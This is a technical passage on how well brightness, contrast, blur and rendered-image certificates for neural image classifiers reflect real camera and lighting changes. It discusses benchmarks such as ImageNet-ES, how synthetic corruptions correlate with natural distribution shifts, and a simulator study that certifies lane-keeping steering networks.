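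### Doubling the light

Suppose the light on the whole scene doubles while the exposure stays the same. The sensor readings double, and after the tone curve the stored values rise by a factor of 2^(1/2.2), or about 1.37. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.274, 0.685 and 1.096, and the camera clips the last one to 1. A contrast factor of 1.37 therefore reproduces the change exactly until clipping starts. Every value above 0.73 ends up at 1, so a grey wall at 0.75 and a white van at 0.95 become indistinguishable.

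A brightness offset alone fits much worse. The first two values rise by 0.074 and 0.185, so the best single offset misses both by 0.056, or 14 levels out of 255.

How well brightness and contrast reproduce a change of light depends on the tone curve, which maps light intensity u to pixel value x. The sRGB standard for computer images uses x = 1.055·u^(1/2.4) − 0.055 for all but the darkest tones. Under this curve, doubling the light multiplies the pixel value by 1.335 and adds 0.018, so reproducing it requires changing both contrast and brightness. Many cameras bend the curve further or brighten dark regions separately, and then no combination of the two settings matches the change exactly.

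*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) defines contrast differently, relative to a mean pixel value of 0.2585. If the formula stretches values away from that mean, as is usual, a factor of 1.37 darkens a pixel from 0.2 to 0.178, whereas doubling the light would brighten it to 0.274. Matching the effect of the extra light would also require adding a brightness offset of 0.096, but the paper verifies contrast and brightness separately.

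The tone curve also affects which contrast range to choose. Under the 1/2.2 curve, the ImageNet contrast range of 0.6 to 1.4 corresponds to 0.33 to 2.1 times the original light. A sensor whose gain varies by 5% needs a contrast range of only about 0.977 to 1.022 under the same curve, rather than 0.95 to 1.05 when pixel values are proportional to light.

Automatic exposure compensates for much larger changes in daylight. But it responds to the whole view, so a bright sky entering the frame can darken a road sign in the image even if the light on the sign stays the same.

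### Where the formula fails

Most scenes have several light sources, such as direct sun and blue sky. When a cloud covers the sun, sunlit surfaces lose more light than shaded ones, so a single scaling factor cannot fit both. Glossy surfaces add highlights that move with the light or the camera, and a clipped highlight contains no information about the surface beneath it.

Modelling coloured light requires a separate factor for each colour. Suppose red light rises by 30% and blue light falls by 30%. A white road marking with a stored value of 0.8 in all three colours changes to about 0.90 in red, 0.80 in green and 0.68 in blue. The usual formula changes all three colours equally, so it can only make the marking grey, and its best match is off by 0.11 in red and blue. The camera's white balance is designed to correct such colour casts, but it too can change when objects enter the frame.

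Stray light adds to the sensor readings before the tone curve is applied, so it brightens dark pixels more than light ones in the stored image. If it adds 0.05 to every sensor reading, a stored value of 0.2 rises to 0.315, while 0.8 rises only to 0.829. A lower contrast factor combined with a brightness offset fits the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to within 0.012. In a picture with every tone from black to white, the best combination has a largest error of about 0.05. Glare from a low sun is harder to match because it often forms streaks and patches.

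A photographer can brighten a picture in three ways, each with a side effect that a contrast factor leaves out. Raising the ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity) can add noise, a slower shutter can blur motion, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*).

Noise matters most in dim light. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Raising the camera's sensitivity amplifies the noise along with the picture. A 224-pixel ImageNet crop has about 150,000 colour values. If every value should be stored as 0.5, a uniform mid-grey, the worst one will typically be off by about 0.01 at 10,000 photons per pixel and 0.10 at 100, before any noise reduction. The larger error is more than three times 8/255, the larger radius that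 Melis and colleagues use for certified training.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* accounts for noise directly by testing brightness changes of up to 0.5 jointly with independent pixel changes of up to 0.2 on 1,145 correctly classified images. According to the paper, noise reduction and knowledge of the camera can limit the noise a network has to tolerate.

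JPEG compression comes last. It divides the picture into small blocks and rounds off their fine detail. The resulting error depends on the content of each block, so a factor and an offset cannot reproduce it.

### Which proofs allow for clipping?

Semantify-NN represents clipping exactly. Smoothing has difficulty with clipping because its theorems require two changes in a row to equal one combined change. Doubling and then halving the light should return a pixel of 0.8 to its original value, but if the pixel is clipped after the doubling, it goes to 1 and then to 0.73.

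Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, note that smoothing research usually ignores clipping and rounding, a setting they call "idealized". Li and colleagues leave out clipping, and the method of Korzh and colleagues relies on the same rule for combining changes, so neither method's contrast certificates cover the clipped image in the camera's file.

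Placing a clipping step in front of the classifier solves the problem for a verifier that analyses the network itself, but not for smoothing. A smoothed system receives a picture that the camera has already clipped, then randomly brightens or darkens copies of it. Some darkened copies will have a pixel value of 0.73 where the theorem assumes 0.8.

Clipping in the starting photograph can cause a similar error in the other direction. If the sky has clipped to white, a contrast factor of 0.7 turns it a flat grey, whereas a shorter exposure might have recorded clouds. Even a verifier that models clipping exactly cannot recover the lost detail, so the starting photograph should be dark enough to avoid clipping.

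### Certificates for the tone curve

Muravev and Petiushko certify gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power γ. It leaves black at 0 and white at 1, so it never causes clipping. It can describe a difference between tone curves, such as a change of exponent from 1/2.2 to 1/2.4, which corresponds to γ = 0.917. But it models extra light poorly. Under the 1/2.2 curve, doubling the light raises a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.685 and a value of 0.2 to 0.274. The power that raises 0.5 to 0.685 raises 0.2 to 0.416.

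Applying two gamma corrections multiplies their powers, so the method draws γ from a distribution over positive numbers whose median is 1. If the winning label comes up with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the certificate covers every γ between

√(log p / log ½) and √(log(1 − p) / log ½).

For p = 0.9, the range is 0.39 to 1.82.

In the idealized setting, 81% of CIFAR-10 images had certificates for gamma powers from 0.154 to 2.44. With pixel values rounded to 8 bits, only 13% to 33% had certificates, even for much narrower ranges (0.71 to 1.33 and 0.86 to 1.15). To cover the rounding error, the method adds an inner round of smoothing with pixel noise, which leaves time for far fewer gamma samples and requires the network to tolerate the noise. The lower share therefore doesn't show that rounding itself confuses the network. The limit on the rounding error is also an estimate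 meant to hold in only 90% of cases.

On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 66% of images for powers from 0.5 to 1 and the same share for powers from 1 to 2. They certified 62% for powers from 0.8 to 1.4 combined with contrast factors from 0.6 to 2. This combination can represent a change of exposure through an uncertain tone curve, although the theorem does not account for rounding or clipping.

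### Certificates for uneven light and blur

A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that changes smoothly across the picture. For example, the factor 1.1 − 0.2h, where h runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, brightens the left edge by 10% and darkens the right edge by 10%. Such fields can describe the darkening many lenses cause towards the corners, or the uneven light from a lamp to one side of the scene, but not hard-edged shadows.

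VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs, included bias fields on CIFAR-10 in 2022. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), each field has 16 parameters that can each vary by up to 0.06, and extra layers in front of the classifier apply the field to the image. Because there are so few inputs, the method can handle fairly large networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reports analysing models with up to 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and medical scans.

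Blur mixes neighbouring pixels according to a small table of weights called a kernel. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio cover camera shake, box blur (a plain average over a square of pixels) and sharpening. They make each kernel a linear function of its strength, so if strength zero leaves the picture unchanged, every setting in between is a blend of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one. For example, if full-strength shake spreads a bright point evenly over five pixels, half strength leaves 60% of the brightness in the centre pixel and puts 10% in each of the other four. A real exposure half as long would instead smear the point evenly over about half the distance.

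The tone curve causes another mismatch. A lens or a moving camera mixes light before the curve, but these kernels mix stored values after it. On a blurred edge between black and white, a pixel that receives equal light from both sides has a stored value of 0.73, but a kernel applied to the stored picture gives 0.5. A verifier could fix this by blurring the light values before applying the tone curve, which adds one more nonlinear step.

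In dim light, a long exposure and high sensitivity can cause blur and noise together. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* that existing tools handle either independent pixel noise or a few predefined blur patterns. Their method, VeriDou, allows a much wider range of blur kernels and adds pixel changes on top. This fits the containment premise better, because the set it checks also includes images close to each blurred one.

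Hao and colleagues use a network to imitate effects that have no simple formula, such as defocus, and include the network's approximation error in their analysis. But the network learns from software-generated blur, so a small error shows only that it closely matches the software, whose blur may still differ from that of a real lens.

The infrared blur model of Refaeli and colleagues is supported by laboratory measurements, but verification is slow. Its four parameters are the fire's intensity, the width of the blur and two coordinates for the fire's position within a pixel. Successful proofs took more than two hours on average, even though the detector has only about 92,000 parameters and its input is 25 pixels wide. When only the fire's intensity varied, the verifier settled every case within five minutes.

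### Photographs under controlled light

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs, to measure the effect of light and camera settings directly. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each with the ceiling lamps on and off. They used automatic exposure and either 64 or 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

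The table gives the accuracy of some of the models tested in 2024, using the half of the pictures with 27 manual combinations. Current models may score differently.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with digital augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
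| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Exposure changes by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest manual settings, whereas the ImageNet contrast range from 0.6 to 1.4 covers a factor of about 6. Some of the photographs no longer show what the object is, so no certificate should include them. More surprisingly, four of the six models in the table did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. This may be due to how the camera measured a bright screen in a dark room, and may not apply to ordinary photography.

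Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different kinds of images. They tested it on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, which contains digital changes such as added noise and blur:

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Also digitally altered | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by studio photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
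| Studio photographs and digital changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digital changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points and slightly lowered it on ImageNet-ES. Training on studio photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, but some of that gain may come from familiarity with the screen and camera, since the training and test photographs came from the same studio. In the first table, a ResNet-50 with digital augmentation does much better on ImageNet-ES than the plain version, but the two also differ in their pretraining data. These results do not show that digital augmentation is useless for real cameras.

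### The re-examination of ImageNet-ES-Diverse

A screen produces its own light, so room lighting affects its picture less than it affects an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, made from printed pictures. It contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures under six lighting conditions. The paper uses it to test Lens, a method that tries several camera settings and keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident.

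Another group has since re-examined this benchmark. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the pictures again and photographed them in four new set-ups. They then averaged the accuracy of 12 model configurations:

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% |
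| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

The four new set-ups used the same camera, lighting levels and manual settings, so the 34-point range between them comes mainly from print size and framing. Most of the small prints were about 2 cm wide, compared with 13 cm for the large ones. The advantage of Lens over automatic exposure also disappeared.

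The first new set-up followed the published description of the original as closely as possible, yet its accuracy with automatic exposure was almost twice that of the original. Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible reasons: print quality, lighting, differences between cameras, and exposure metering that responded to the white page around the picture. They could not test these explanations without the original uncropped photographs.

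With only 20 pictures, the standard error could be as large as 11 percentage points at an accuracy near 54%, and using 12 models does not make the sample of pictures larger. The comparison is still informative because every set-up used the same pictures, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 28% and 88%. But Lens and automatic exposure differed by at most 1.6 points in the new set-ups, which is too little to show which is better. A further test with real objects used only four scale models under three lighting conditions. Automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%, a gap equivalent to little more than one of the 12 combinations of object and light.

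A physical benchmark may therefore be a poor reference for realism, because accuracy on its photographs can reflect the printer and the framing as much as the light. A better way to measure the residual of a brightness and contrast family is to compare two photographs of the same print, taken with the same set-up under different light. Comparing a photograph with the original digital file would count flaws in the print as effects of the light. Photographs of real objects would be better still, because changing the light on a flat print cannot cast new shadows across the scene it depicts.

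## Does robustness to synthetic changes predict robustness to natural ones?

Transformation certificates can be defended indirectly, even if their formulas are unrealistic. A network that withstands computed rotations and brightness changes may have learned to rely on more stable features of a scene, and so may also handle shadows, glare and parallax. This is a statistical claim about how networks tend to behave, and the proof does not support it because it covers only the transformation family and any certified slack.

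If robustness to synthetic image changes matters only because it predicts performance on real photographs, the case for proofs is weaker, since an ordinary test on altered images might predict that performance just as well with far less computation. Most of the evidence comes from such tests. They compare accuracy under synthetic corruptions, which are computed on a finished digital image, with accuracy under natural distribution shifts, which arise from how people took the photographs.

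### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest of the early comparisons, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection process with new photographs; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and two sets of video frames.

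A classifier that does well on ordinary test images usually does well on new ones too, so a high score on new photographs may only reflect a good classifier. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to 78 standard models, trained without any special attempt at robustness. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the ordinary test set and acc₂ on the shifted one, the effective robustness is

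ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. (The trend is a straight line after each accuracy p is converted to log(p/(1 − p)).)

Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary images and 75% on the new ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that standard models scoring 80% on the ordinary images typically get 68% on the new ones, and those scoring 90% typically get 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4, although the second is more accurate on both sets. Positive effective robustness is therefore not enough to make a training method useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes acc₂, the accuracy on the new images.

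On ImageNetV2, the trend fits the standard models almost perfectly, and most methods meant to improve robustness leave a model close to it. The main exceptions are some models trained on far more data, and even they gain little. In the best case, accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

### Which corruptions predicted natural robustness?

The table gives the correlation between effective robustness to each synthetic change and to each natural shift, leaving out the standard models. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the last two columns, a model has to correctly label every image in a set of up to 21 neighbouring, similar-looking video frames.

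| Synthetic change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet video, single frames | YouTube video, single frames | ImageNet video, neighbouring frames | YouTube video, neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
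| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Average of pixel attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.24 for the first entry.)

Robustness to brightness changes and some blurs predicts results on new photographs better than robustness to the average corruption does, which is mildly encouraging for certificates over those changes. Neighbouring video frames are closer to what a certificate is meant to cover, since the scene stays the same while the view changes slightly. For these frames, robustness to brightness changes is a poor predictor, and robustness to contrast changes is a misleading one.

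The negative correlations for contrast probably come from networks trained against pixel attacks. These networks do better on neighbouring frames than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but Taori and colleagues observe that they lose robustness to contrast changes. With fewer of them in the collection, the correlation might be quite different.

The correlation also depends on how the synthetic change is implemented. The figures for brightness, contrast and blur come from the published ImageNet-C files, which contain JPEG compression. When the team applied its own version of the brightness change in memory, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

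A correlation also doesn't show that training for a corruption will help. Taori and colleagues included networks trained on particular changes:

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | −0.36 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 75.3% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 72.0% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50, motion blur | 67.5% | +1.49 |
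| ResNet-50, defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.30 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 69.8% | +0.46 |
| ResNet-18, rotation (six versions) | 65.4% to 71.3% | −0.05 to +1.23 |

Robustness to brightness changes had the highest correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 of any synthetic change tested, yet training on brightness changes shifted effective robustness by less than a tenth of a point. Training on motion blur raised effective robustness by nearly 2 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 9, so the network would still do worse on ImageNetV2. This matters for certificates because certified training also directly optimizes robustness to synthetic changes.

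Synthetic training did help in some cases. On single frames from YouTube videos, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression was 6.3 points more accurate than the ordinary version. A combination of two digital augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. However, DeepAugment, one of the two methods, gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

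### Better selections of corruptions

Averaging many corruptions may be a poor way to summarise robustness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for better selections of corruptions. They started with 40 and measured how far training on one protects a network against another. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of protection into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

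They then drew 1,000 random selections of each type and compared 21 models' average loss of accuracy on each selection with their loss on five natural test sets:

| Categories in the selection | Corruptions per category | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.748 |

A selection of corruptions was more predictive when it covered more categories, included more corruptions, and gave each category equal weight. Making the 12-corruption selections increasingly unbalanced lowered the average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680. The differences were consistent but modest. Two existing benchmarks had average correlations of 0.702 and 0.650, and both beat the new selections on ImageNetV2.

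The correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy without subtracting a trend. They state that their models have comparable ordinary accuracy, but Taori and colleagues measured two of the designs, a ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs, at 69.8% and 84.2%. If better classifiers lose less accuracy under every kind of change, that alone produces a positive correlation.

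Across the 21 models, losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. Robustness to brightness is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to blur or rotation, even when all the changes are synthetic. A certificate over one or two transformations covers a very narrow selection of these changes.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

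Both studies describe the models of their time, mostly classifiers trained on ImageNet alone. More recent results point in different directions.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the networks learned from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The team compared their scores on 15 synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night:

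| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The paper concludes from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. But the analysis uses raw scores, so part of the correlation may again come from some networks being better overall.

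In the other rows, the correlation depends little on realism. Robustness to synthetic snow predicts robustness to real snow well, although the two look different, and robustness to pasted-on frost predicts robustness to real fog better than robustness to synthetic fog does. A high correlation therefore can't show that the synthetic images resemble the real ones, which the containment premise requires. The low correlation between brightness and night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption lightens a picture, whereas night darkens it.

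*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that vision transformers, a newer type of network, ranked differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, a network trained from scratch scored 72.2% and a fine-tuned one 75.5%, while three networks trained by distillation (learning from another network) scored between 70.7% and 71.2%. This is weak evidence because the first two figures come from one training run each. Training length also had a large effect, as one distilled network rose from 64.5% to 70.7% when it completed its training schedule, with no change to its structure.

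Pretraining on large datasets helps on both controlled and real-world datasets, but it helps more on the controlled ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on controlled datasets but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones. In the same paper, large foundation models did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones.

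The weak correlation found in 2020 between robustness to synthetic changes and robustness to natural ones has not clearly disappeared, but whether it holds for large vision-language models is an open question. Training on more data was the main exception in the 2020 results, so the older correlations may not carry over to these models. Settling the question would require testing many of them and adjusting for their ordinary accuracy.

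### Tests of certified networks

Li and colleagues tested their smoothed classifiers on changes that the certificates do not cover. They ran the versions built for the combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation on 19 corruptions at the highest severity, with 500 images for each. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 as ImageNet-C does to ImageNet. AugMix is a training method that mixes several digitally altered copies of each picture. It provides no certificate.

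| | Ordinary network | AugMix | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 53.9% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-C, average | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian blur | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet-C, fog | 24.0% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |

The smoothed classifier beats the ordinary network on average, but on ImageNet-C most of the gain comes from pixelation and Gaussian blur. Without those two, the smoothed classifier averages 19.3% and the ordinary network 18.6%. The smoothed classifier was also trained with Gaussian blur, and pixelation removes fine detail in much the same way, so neither is a good test of robustness to unfamiliar changes.

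Training also included brightness changes, but the smoothed classifier did 21 points worse than the ordinary network on the brightness corruption. Some of that gap reflects its lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 61.6%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 77.6% and 88.6%. The strongest brightness corruption also exceeds the certified range of 0.2, so the result does not contradict any certificate. But it shows that preparing a network for a certified range can make it less accurate than an ordinary network just outside that range.

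Li and colleagues describe these tests as a model of physical attacks, but software produced every corruption. Evidence from new photographs is scarcer. Taori and colleagues included nine ResNet-50 networks trained for randomized smoothing with pixel noise rather than with transformations. Three of them, trained on noise alone, compare with an otherwise similar network as follows:

| Training noise (standard deviation) | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
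|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 41.8% | +0.31 |
| 0.25 | 70.3% | 40.7% | +0.28 |
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 39.8% | +0.04 |
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 34.9% | +0.12 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 22.6 points, and effective robustness near zero means that accuracy on the new photographs fell by about as much as that loss would predict. The other six networks, which also had adversarial training, had effective robustness between −0.45 and +0.23. These scores may come from single runs of the networks rather than from the smoothed vote.

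The results on video are slightly better. Networks trained against pixel attacks, a group that overlaps with the smoothing networks, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring ImageNet video frames and 4.9 on YouTube frames. Although the ResNet-50 versions lost less accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 when the view changed, they started from a lower level and were still 8.5 points less accurate on the ImageNet frames and 0.7 points less accurate on the YouTube frames.

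Very few studies have tested transformation-certified networks on natural photographs. The closest is the robot-arm test by Hu and colleagues, which used a real camera but no certificates.

### From many models to one

Even a strong correlation across models is weak evidence about a particular one. Suppose that both scores follow bell curves and that a network's synthetic score is one standard deviation above average. Its natural score still has a 40% chance of being below average if the correlation is 0.24, and a 12% chance if it is 0.759. The stronger correlation may be good enough for choosing which of several networks to develop further, but not for relying on one of them to find a runway.

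Correlation also doesn't measure absolute accuracy. If every network's accuracy in real fog were exactly half its accuracy in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but a network with 90% accuracy in synthetic fog would have only 45% in real fog.

The deployed network may differ from the networks in which the correlation was found. Networks that verifiers can handle are often small and specially trained, whereas the studies above mostly cover large, ordinary ones. Also, once developers train a network to score well on a transformation formula, its score may stop predicting robustness to other changes, as happened with brightness training.

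### Certify, then photograph

A more direct experiment would test whether certificates predict failures in one network. Engineers would photograph a sample of scenes from the operational design domain, run the verifier on each photograph and record which ones it certifies. After that, they would photograph the same scenes again under measured changes and count the wrong labels.

The changes should be physical. A geared mount can roll the camera by a known angle, and a light meter can record the illumination. Each measurement must then be converted to the certificate's parameters. If the certificate covers rolls up to 10 degrees and the mount is accurate to 0.2 degrees, only photographs with a measured roll of up to 9.8 degrees count as in range. For contrast factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and a camera with the 1/2.2 tone curve, the light may vary from about 0.79 to 1.23 times its original level.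 Real objects are better than prints or screens because of the problems with ImageNet-ES and its successor.

If a system with a deterministic certificate gave a wrong label inside the certified range, the residual would help to explain why. A residual larger than the certified slack suggests a problem with the formula, while a smaller one suggests an error in the verifier or the measurements. For a smoothed system, the engineers would have to test the vote itself.

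The comparison also needs controls. Repeated photographs with nothing changed show how often sensor noise alone flips a label. Photographs of scenes that the network labelled correctly but the verifier could not certify show whether a certificate helps predict real failures. If 2% of certified scenes and 10% of uncertified ones produce a wrong label, the certificate is a useful warning signal even though its formula is imperfect, but if both rates are 2%, it has shown no predictive value under those changes. Testing an ordinary network on the same photographs would show whether certified training lost more accuracy than it saved.

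Because photographs of the same scene are not independent, the engineers should count scenes rather than photographs. If 6 of 300 certified scenes produce at least one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. If none do, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independently chosen scenes without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of scene and change that the engineers photographed.

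## Can rendered or learned images give a more realistic certified set?

Formulas such as contrast scaling and homographies cannot add a cast shadow or reveal the wall behind a parked car. Several research groups therefore build the certified set from images produced by a driving simulator, a three-dimensional scene model or a network trained on photographs. These look much more like camera images than a dimmed or rotated photograph does, but a proof over them also depends on whatever produced them.

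### Blending two simulator frames

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues certified small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. At each of many positions along a road, the CARLA simulator renders a clear frame and a degraded one (fog, night or low sun) from exactly the same camera pose. The certified family at that position contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

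The verifier cuts the range of s into 16 pieces, uses bound propagation to enclose the steering output on each piece, and keeps the worst result.

Rendered endpoints can include effects that simple formulas miss. At night, for example, the simulator turns on the car's headlights, which brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

The team tried three other ideas before settling on blends. One was the standard fog formula, which matched the rendered fog quite well but affected the network much more strongly. Another was ACDC, the set of real adverse-weather photographs from the previous section. It pairs each photograph with a clear view of the same place, but the two come from separate drives, so viewpoint and traffic differ as well as the weather. The third was rain, which failed because the simulator draws it partly at random, leaving no fixed endpoint to blend towards.

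### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The simulated car is 2.164 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. The car travels at a constant speed v of 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), and the distance L between its axles is 3.005 metres. If a small steering error Δ persists for T seconds, the car's heading drifts steadily and it moves sideways by

v²·T²·Δ / (2L).

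With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres, so the tolerance is 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the 70 degrees that the network treats as full steering. The team chose T by finding how large a steering bias made the car start to leave its lane on a simulated highway, then used the same T on an arterial road with tighter corners.

At each position, the verifier compares the network's steering on the blended image with its steering on the clear frame, then averages the differences over the lap. The network passes if no choice of blending strengths, one per position, pushes the average beyond the tolerance in either direction.

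With ten possible strengths at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road, testing every case by driving would mean covering 10^133 combinations. But the criterion is an average, so the worst combination has the worst strength at each position, and the proof needs only 133 × 16 = 2,128 separate bounds. Computing them takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating the drive.

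### The sixteen cases

The study trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and one on a mixture of all four conditions. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre in three laps, converted to metres, and whether the certificate succeeded:

| Training | Condition | Highway, distance | Highway, certified | Arterial, distance | Arterial, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
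| Clear | Clear | 0.28 | Trivially | 0.42 | Trivially |
| Clear | Fog | 0.40 | Yes | Left the lane | No |
| Clear | Night | Left the lane | No | Left the lane | No |
| Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No | Left the lane | No |
| Mixed | Clear | 0.12 | Trivially | 0.40 | Trivially |
| Mixed | Fog | 0.11 | Yes | 0.59 | No |
| Mixed | Night | 0.26 | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 | Yes | 0.67 | Yes |

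The four clear cases hold trivially because the clear frame is the reference, so the difference is zero. The certificate agrees with the driving result in ten of the other twelve cases: all six on the highway and four of six on the arterial road. The highway agreements are weaker evidence because the team fitted T to driving on that road.

No certified network steered the car out of its lane, but the one certified for low sun on the arterial road used almost all the available room. The same network stayed within 0.30 metres at night, where certification failed. The certificate is therefore a poor guide to how much room the car has left.

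The two disagreements are the false alarms described in the section on the containment premise, which involve the mixed-trained network in fog and at night on the arterial road. They occur only when the strength varies from position to position. The average error can then reach 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and, in the opposite direction, 1.210 times the tolerance at night.

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network trained only on clear images failed between the test cases. On the arterial road, its average error at full strength is 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times under a low sun. Checking only the endpoints would have certified both conditions. At intermediate strengths, however, the error peaks at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times under a low sun (s = 0.60).

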